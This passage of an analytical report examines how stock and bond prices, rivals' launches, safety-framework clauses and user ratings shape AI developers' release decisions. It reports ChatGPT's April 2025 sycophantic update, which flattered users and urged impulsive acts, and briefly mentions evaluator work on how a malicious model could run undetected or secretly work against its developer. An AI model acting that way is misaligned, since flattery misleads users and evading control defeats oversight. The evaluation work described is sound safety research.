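These are plain price changes, with no expected return subtracted, and Taboga says that they are not estimates of cause and effect. Both windows were during earnings season, and the July one also overlapped with a wider decline in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The windows also differ in length, since the July figures cover two trading days.

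The contrast is sharper after a rough adjustment for market movements. With the same assumed beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was −14.0% in January 2025 and only −1.6% in July 2026, so the market's general fall could account for most of its July loss. The market's fall can't account for Zhipu's 35.1% loss under any plausible beta. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 came out, so competition is a likely reason for at least part of its loss.

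Taboga concludes from the July losses that companies should lose less when a rival model appears if they own the parts of the service customers buy besides the model, such as computing capacity, software tools and support. An open-weight release gives customers only the model, without those parts or a company they can sue. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi all develop AI models and own large businesses around them, and their shares fell only slightly or rose.

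This is plausible, but the share prices are weak evidence for it. Suppose AI models made up 5% of Alibaba's value and that part of the company lost 35%, as Zhipu did. Alibaba's shares would then fall by less than 2%, which nobody could tell apart from ordinary movement. Large companies' shares would barely move whether or not their AI businesses had any protection.

The comparison's only prices for Anthropic and OpenAI themselves come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Neither company had listed its shares in July 2026, so traders were betting on what the shares would be worth later. The contracts had a narrow group of traders and may have had few buyers and sellers at any moment, in which case a handful of orders could move the price. Taboga includes them to widen the evidence but cautions against comparing them with ordinary shares. OpenAI's larger fall may mean that traders thought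 it more exposed than Anthropic to a cheaper competitor, but a 3.2-point difference over two days in such a market could easily be noise.

Investors' first response to R1 also proved mistaken. They sold Nvidia shares because they expected demand for chips to suffer, but the company's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Cheaper models led people to use AI much more. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many developers' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. A developer that had cut its computing plans because of the sell-off would have regretted it.

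### Government bonds around thirty releases

Two cases leave a lot of room for coincidence. Averaging over many releases helps, because unrelated good and bad news should roughly cancel out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

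Bond prices can reflect what investors expect from AI. A share price can change because investors expect different profits, but a safe bond's payments are fixed, so its price mostly reflects how much investors value money in the future compared with money now. If they came to believe that AI would make everybody much richer, they would have less reason to save, and bond yields would rise. (A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today, and it rises when the bond's price falls.) Yields should also rise if investors think AI might kill everyone, since they might not live to spend their savings. Greater uncertainty should lower yields, because people who are unsure about their future income tend to save more.

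Bond yields fell around the releases of new models. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks after a release. Much of it came before the release, starting 10 to 15 trading days ahead. Leaks are one possible reason, because outsiders often see models early. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

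Andrews and Farboodi had only thirty release dates, and bond yields move for many other reasons, so their result could have been a coincidence. They checked this mainly with a permutation test. They replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and measured how yields moved around those days, repeating this 5,000 times. The share of random draws with a change as extreme as the real one gives the p-value, the probability of seeing such a change if releases had no effect.

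They also ran a time-shift test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole series of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. Unlike a test with random dates, this accounts for developers releasing models in response to one another. But it requires a long stretch of data after each release, so they could use only 22 of the 30 dates.

After allowing for the many types of bond they looked at, Andrews and Farboodi report these p-values:

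| Trading days on each side of the release | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |

Only one of the four p-values is below the usual 5% threshold. Testing two windows also makes a chance finding more likely, and correcting for that by doubling the smaller permutation p-value raises it to 7.8%. The evidence that yields fall around releases in general is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the average decline alone implies.

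The fall in yields around model releases is stronger once good news is separated from bad. Andrews and Farboodi used the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for when the first general AI system would arrive. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 "faster" releases, with a corrected p-value of 0.7% in the 15-day window and 4.0% in the 30-day window. The researchers found no significant change around the 13 "slower" releases.

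Andrews and Farboodi also tested directly whether larger shifts in the forecast went with larger changes in yields, because a significant result in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when one is smaller. The two were correlated in the 15-day window, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-protected bonds. In the 30-day window, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

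Another difficulty is that the windows overlap heavily. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and each window covers 31 trading days, 15 on each side of the date. Without overlap, those sixteen windows would fill almost two years of trading. The method separates the effects of different releases by assuming that they simply add up. Dropping any single release leaves the pattern much the same. This is reassuring because GPT-4 and the first Claude both came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, which had its own effect on bonds.

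If the falls are real, their meaning is still open. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations:

- Investors may expect less economic growth, or think an extreme outcome less likely. In a simple model, the falls imply that each release lowered expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points for all 30. This is hard to believe, since the falls were largest around good news for AI, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the estimates surprisingly large.
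- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares. People who hold mainly safe bonds may then expect to be worse off, and save more, even if the economy as a whole grows faster.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save more of their money and put some of it into bonds.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

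None of these explains why yields fell on good news without rising on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "slower" releases were not really bad news. The forecast probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 points around the "slower" releases and 1.3 points around the "faster" ones. Most of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast passed 95% and had little room to rise.

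They found less of a reaction in the stock market. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the 30 releases, apart from brief stretches early in the window. So the sell-off after R1, which is not among the 30, is a bad guide to how Nvidia's shares usually react to a new model. They also found that the extra interest companies pay compared with the government rose around the "slower" releases, so a disappointing model may coincide with slightly more expensive borrowing for American companies.

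### Open-weight and closed models

The 30 releases came from developers that keep the trained parameters of their flagship models private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of the analysis to 47 models, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points by 15 trading days after a closed release, but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after an open-weight release. When both kinds were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

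The evidence is stronger for the fall in yields around closed releases, where p-values are 1% or less, than for the rise around open-weight releases, where they range from 4% to 8%. In several of Björkegren's further checks, the rise is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. The difference between the two groups is more robust than the rise itself.

Open-weight models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren tested whether ability, distance from the best model of the day, or national origin could explain the gap, and found that none did so consistently. One possible explanation is that open-weight models let many ordinary companies invest in building their own AI systems, which raises interest rates if they borrow to do it. The two kinds of release may also have happened to coincide with different bond market conditions, which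 is hard to rule out with so few releases.

Andrews and Farboodi get their strongest result by separating releases that brought the Metaculus forecast closer from those that pushed it back, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference between the two groups. Andrews and Farboodi report that adding Meta and DeepSeek to their sample changes little. The two papers cover different models and periods, so they could both be right. But a pattern that depends this much on which releases a researcher includes can't support a theory yet. Both papers do find that long-term yields fall around closed releases.

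### Shares that move with AI use

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) identifies companies whose shares tend to rise when people use more AI, then examines how those shares perform around a model release.

Their data come from OpenRouter, which they estimate handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure. For every listed American company, they estimated how strongly its share price had moved with that measure over the previous 13 weeks, after adjusting for overall market movements. They sorted the companies into five groups of about 680 each and compared the most exposed group with the least exposed.

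The advertising software company AppLovin had the highest exposure score in the S&P 500, and the travel company Expedia also ranked high. The vaccine maker Moderna came last, and the chip designer AMD was near the bottom. Technology companies averaged close to zero. A high score means only that a company's shares moved with AI use in this period, whatever the reason.

Borri and colleagues then looked at 29 releases by five "frontier" developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by others. The table gives the return of the most exposed group minus that of the least exposed, from the day of the release to five trading days later, with t-statistics in brackets:

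| Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Market movements | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Five standard factors | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The factors are known patterns in share returns, such as differences between small and large companies. Momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, matters here because the most exposed companies' shares had already risen more over the previous year.

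The result for frontier releases is clear without adjustment. With the fullest adjustment, it falls by almost half and is significant only at the 10% level. When adjusted for five factors alone, it is not significant even at that level. The figures also do not establish that frontier releases matter more than others. The adjusted gap between the two groups is 0.68 points, and a rough calculation that treats the groups as independent gives a t-statistic of about 1.1 for that gap.

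The choice of window matters in this study too, as the results for R1 show. Borri and colleagues date the model's release to 20 January, when American markets were closed for a holiday, so they start counting on 21 January. The window used in the table includes the sell-off on 27 January, but the shorter windows they also report do not.

Exposed companies also did better in weeks without a launch. Over the whole period, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by 0.60% a week. Leaving out the weeks with a frontier release reduced this to 0.34%, which was still significant. Investors seem to learn much of their AI news between launches, so a developer that postpones a release does not stop them from getting other news about AI.

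### What a developer can learn from these prices

The studies offer little evidence on how a developer's own investors respond to a release, which is what an executive deciding whether to release a model would most like to know. Most of the prices they examine are for securities issued by chip suppliers, rivals, unrelated companies or the US government. The main exceptions are the shares of Google and Meta, for which AI is one business among several, and the thinly traded futures.

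Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 will help, though not soon. Gong estimates expected returns from prices going back about 120 trading days before the event, and Anthropic's shares will not have that much history until about mid-May 2027. Borri and colleagues go back 250 trading days, which would mean waiting until November 2027. Until then, anyone calculating an abnormal return for Anthropic has to guess its beta or estimate it from a few weeks of unusually volatile trading.

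Other companies' share prices can still matter to a developer if those companies have invested in it, as Nvidia has in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If either developer announced a way to train models with far fewer chips, Nvidia's shares could fall as they did after R1's release. This gives both developers a conflict of interest, though none of these studies shows that a developer has held back such news.

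The bond results have limited practical importance. If a release lowered the interest rate on a $15 billion bond sale like Meta's by 0.15 percentage points, the borrower would save $22.5 million a year, which is small for a company that borrows on this scale. Its rivals could also borrow more cheaply, so the saving would give it no advantage over them.

The studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, "faster" releases with "slower" ones, and frontier developers with others, but none compares well-tested models with poorly tested ones. They therefore can't show whether investors reward a developer for finishing its safety work before a launch. To find out, researchers would need to compare how share prices respond to safety announcements.

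None of the studies tests whether a market reaction changed a later release decision. The permutation test assumes that release dates within a year are as good as random, and therefore that developers do not time launches by the market. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their results would be invalid if developers did. If a company prefers to launch when interest rates are low and investors are optimistic, yields would tend to fall before releases even if no release caused the fall, and the data do show yields falling early.

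Andrews and Farboodi checked for a related problem by drawing their random dates from days with other scheduled news, such as central bank meetings and technology conferences. The falls around "faster" releases remained significant for long-term bonds. But that check would not show whether a developer had waited for a good week. Developers probably pay more attention to rivals and to whether the model is ready than to bond yields, so any resulting bias is likely to be small.

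## What happens to a developer's plans when a rival launches?

The influence of rivals' launches on release decisions is better documented than that of share prices, because employees and executives have talked about it in public. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, but this doesn't show that OpenAI reacts to rivals more strongly than other developers do, because it may only be that more of its staff talk to journalists.

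### Reports of hurried testing

In May 2024, OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported, citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

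In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automating tests had saved time.

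Both accounts could be true. An automated test can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a few days of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a few weeks did in 2023. But automation helps most with known dangers, and people still need time to find new ones. OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, or unfinished versions of a model, so part of the work began before the final version existed. A former technical employee called that bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

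The complaint about fine-tuning is harder to answer with automation. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised data, and testers use it to find out how much a model could help a determined attacker. OpenAI had promised such tests, but the Financial Times reported that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same month. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, had complained that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models.

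OpenAI's text gives fine-tuning as an example of a test to run when the company plans to release a model's trained parameters. This makes some sense, because ordinary users can't fine-tune a model that stays on OpenAI's servers unless the company offers that as a service, though someone who stole the model could. If the Financial Times was right, the written rule had become closer to what the company was already doing.

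### The code red of December 2025

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by declaring a "code red", which moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT and delayed several other projects. On 11 December OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, the new model did at least as well as human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

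Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Other executives said selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, which Kahn points out would mean OpenAI had finished it before the code red.

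These details make it very unlikely that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3. They are much weaker evidence about the launch date, because a company can bring forward the release of a model that customers are already trying. An internal launch plan from before Google's release would show whether OpenAI moved the date. Without one, the safest conclusion is that the code red gave the launch extra resources, as Simo conceded.

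If OpenAI did hurry, it is also unclear whether safety suffered. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. The clearest effect of Gemini 3 on OpenAI's schedule was that Altman postponed other products to free up people for ChatGPT.

### After Kimi K3 and DeepSeek R1

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which ranked first on the index where Kimi K3 had ranked third, and Google introduced several models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor gets too close. Taboga notes that the sequence is consistent with this idea but that no public evidence confirms it.

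Nobody trains and tests a frontier model in a few days, so Anthropic must have had Claude Opus 5 nearly ready. Either it had already planned to launch in late July, or it could adjust the date and did. Developers now release models so often that another launch will follow almost any release within days, just by chance.

If developers do keep unreleased models in reserve, a fast response to a rival is less worrying, because the model may already have been through all its tests and the rival's launch would affect only when it is released. A developer without a reserve can respond quickly only by cutting some of its work short. The interval between two launches is therefore a poor measure of how carefully a company tested its model. Outsiders would need to know when testing began and ended.

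A rival's launch can also change the kind of release a developer chooses. Taboga describes open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as part of the American response to DeepSeek R1. The timing doesn't fit Google well, because it released its first open-weight Gemma models in February 2024, almost a year before R1. OpenAI is a better example, because it released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025 after years of keeping its main language models closed. Releasing weights matters more than shifting a launch date by a few weeks, because the developer can't reverse it.

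### OpenAI's rule on careless rivals

Developers have also included clauses about competitors in their safety frameworks. These clauses are better evidence than launch timing because the companies themselves explain how a rival's behaviour could change their decisions.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework deals with a rival that develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability, such as cybersecurity, but only if it:

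- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back up that claim.

Critics responded mainly to OpenAI's one-line summary that it "may adjust our requirements". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Fortune that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told the magazine that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. The full conditions are stricter than the summary suggests, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

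The condition about overall risk is the hardest to apply. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's equally capable model blocks 60%. An attacker who tries each model once has a 41% chance of getting through. If OpenAI relaxes its filters until they block 70%, the attacker's chance rises to 58%, which is surely a meaningful increase. But an attacker who can try the rival's model ten times succeeds more than 99% of the time whatever OpenAI does. So whether relaxing the filters meaningfully increases overall risk depends on how persistent attackers are, and OpenAI would have to estimate that while losing customers to a less restricted product.

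The requirement to stay ahead of the rival doesn't help much either. In the example, it would allow any level above 60%. If every developer had the same rule, one careless company could lead all the others to settle just above its level.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this step, so a rival's release could make OpenAI's planned safeguards look sufficient without any public announcement.

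In August 2026, OpenAI was still applying the framework, which it cited when it slowed work on Astra. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. In a footnote, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

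Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more responsible ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

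Anthropic also says this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it weakened a rule because of what rivals might do later.

Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some safeguards that the old policy would eventually have required may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". But a developer with no rivals could wait for such safeguards without falling behind, so these reasons are not really separate from the main one, competition.

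Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe depends on the developer that pauses being more careful than the ones that overtake it. Outsiders can't easily check this, and every developer has a reason to believe it about itself. In Gan's model, where the labs are alike, one lab that slows down alone still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%.

Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it had to choose. But he argues that people had relied on the old commitments, and that dropping them makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. This loss of trust is serious if Askell and colleagues are right that developers hold back more readily when they expect others to do the same. In a second post, Mowshowitz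 calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". GovAI, an AI governance research centre, is less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers an honest policy to one that the company would not keep, but warns that others may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The new policy still contains some promises about competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

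| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
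| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause |

The last row describes the situation that prompted the rewrite. It is probably the most likely one, and it may already have occurred. In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that its threshold for dramatic acceleration should be considered met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that cites Gizmodo. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October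 and 18 November.

Twelve days after the last of those launches, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run and the general release of some models. It did more than its policy clearly required, even while a rival was moving fast. That counts against the claim that the policy's rewrite left the company free to follow market pressure. But the old commitment was meant for decisions that the company's leaders would rather not make, and they chose this delay themselves.

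Anthropic replaced the old commitment partly with a published list of goals, on which it grades its own progress. It completed one of them on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. So softer goals can produce real safety work, but they don't oblige the company to hold back a model if it misses one.

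### Google's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework linked some of its safeguards to competitors' actions a year before Anthropic's rewrite. The February 2025 version recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It adds that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether others do.

The Google passage is looser than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. OpenAI has to confirm what a rival has done and announce any change, and Anthropic lists situations in which it would delay, but Google sets no comparable test. Hassabis took a similar position at Davos, where he said he would support a pause only if every competitor paused too.

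By April 2025, all three developers had written some version of the idea that one company's caution does less good when others are careless. Each can cite the other two as a reason to keep its exception.

### When rivals copy caution

The same attention to competitors can spread good practices. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its first policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

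Rivals responded faster on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. In it he promised that Anthropic would bring outside evaluators into the company to check its safety practices and report incidents. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Altman announced that day that OpenAI would do the same, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that Hassabis and Musk also posted their agreement with Amodei within hours. Agreeing with an essay commits a company to much less than promising to admit outside evaluators.

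OpenAI had its own reasons to make the promise. More than 15 American states were investigating it over the Hugging Face attack, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic earlier that week had drawn intense attention to both companies. Altman might have offered something similar without Amodei's essay, but the essay does seem to have determined the form of the offer and the day he made it.

The promise was also fairly easy to match, because both companies had already given outsiders access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part during those two months. It examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. For the study, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how a malicious version of Claude could run itself undetected, according to 80,000 Hours'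 *Landmark new METR report*.

### What OpenAI has carried out

OpenAI made its promise within hours, but the contracts took nine weeks. In between, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

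On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed; a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement |
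| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI is giving Apollo substantial access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and its researchers. Apollo's right to publish also looks stronger than METR's was five months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

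Mowshowitz thinks it still falls well short of the access Altman promised in September. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was a main purpose of the original idea.

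All three of the dismissed researchers called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise and said the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They know the company well, but they are in a dispute with it. OpenAI says its terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and it presents the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary accord that Donald Trump brokered with AI companies in late September. That accord encourages developers to work with an independent evaluator, which is a lower standard than treating evaluators almost like employees.

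### Which kinds of caution are cheap to copy

Outside evaluators cost a developer very little. Apollo's six people working for four months did the equivalent of two years of one person's work, which would cost $2 million even at $1 million per person per year. The six-week delay in the earlier invented example cost the firm $300 million. Evaluators also don't have to delay a launch. A published framework costs even less, as long as it lets the company judge its own compliance.

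The larger drawback of evaluators is what they might find. For a company facing state investigations, giving them unrestricted access to its internal messages could produce evidence for a lawsuit. OpenAI left out the kinds of access most likely to reveal something damaging, such as Slack and unrestricted interviews. It may have done so for ordinary security reasons, but companies that copy a rival's good practice seem likely to start with the parts that burden them least.

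Companies are least likely to copy a rival's delay, because doing so means giving up sales. Anthropic, for example, promises that it will delay to match its competitors' safety only when all of them are already careful.

Funding arrangements could still weaken the low-cost practices. CNBC reports that developers and evaluators had not settled who would pay for the work. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income or access has a reason not to offend it. These relationships can become very close. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned the company down.

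Anthropic's promise needs the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. Amodei was describing plans in September, so OpenAI matched an arrangement that was not yet in place. The tester's three weeks inside Anthropic earlier in the year fell far short of the standing access he described. Anthropic's policy offers one specific test of the promise, since the company plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports once its models reach the acceleration threshold. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish their concerns, including about how Anthropic treated them. If the threshold was met in November, as the filing indicates, the next risk report should come with such a review.

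## What do users reward, and how does that change a model?

Users influence a model at two points. Their ratings of its answers can become part of its training, and their behaviour while trying a new version helps the developer decide whether to launch it. Because training follows the ratings automatically, they can change a model without anyone choosing the change, whereas executives have to choose how to respond to a rival's launch.

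### How user behaviour reaches a launch decision

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers first train a general-purpose model to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. One signal may score correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. OpenAI weights each signal, and the weights determine which kind of answer scores highest overall when the signals conflict.

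Once a new version has passed its other checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with that of people on the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI began tracking usage systematically in early 2023. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial at first because researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, retention, the rate at which users returned each day or week, had become an important measure.

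A/B tests measure popularity much better than they measure rare harm. Suppose 100,000 people try each version and about half of them come back the next day. The developer can then detect a difference in retention as small as half a percentage point. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised that share to 0.09%, the test would contain about 90 such people instead of 70, and chance could easily produce that gap. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time of the estimate, the same increase would mean another 160,000 people. The developer would miss even a large increase if nobody was counting these cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

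Subscriptions and business contracts give a slower signal. They matter most when a developer wants to take away something that customers already pay for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

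The update combined a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including better use of customer feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

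An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose a frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer has the higher total as long as user ratings make up less than a third of the weight. User ratings start at 10%, and two separate changes would each add 15 percentage points. The frank answer stays ahead after either change alone, but both together raise user ratings to 40%, and the flattering answer then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

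The results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

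The accounts differ on what expert testers noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, though some testers worried more about the change in tone and style, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a more specific warning than it has described. OpenAI admits that it weighed its testers' doubts against positive results from users and went with the users, which it calls "the wrong call".

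The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Complaints started at once. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

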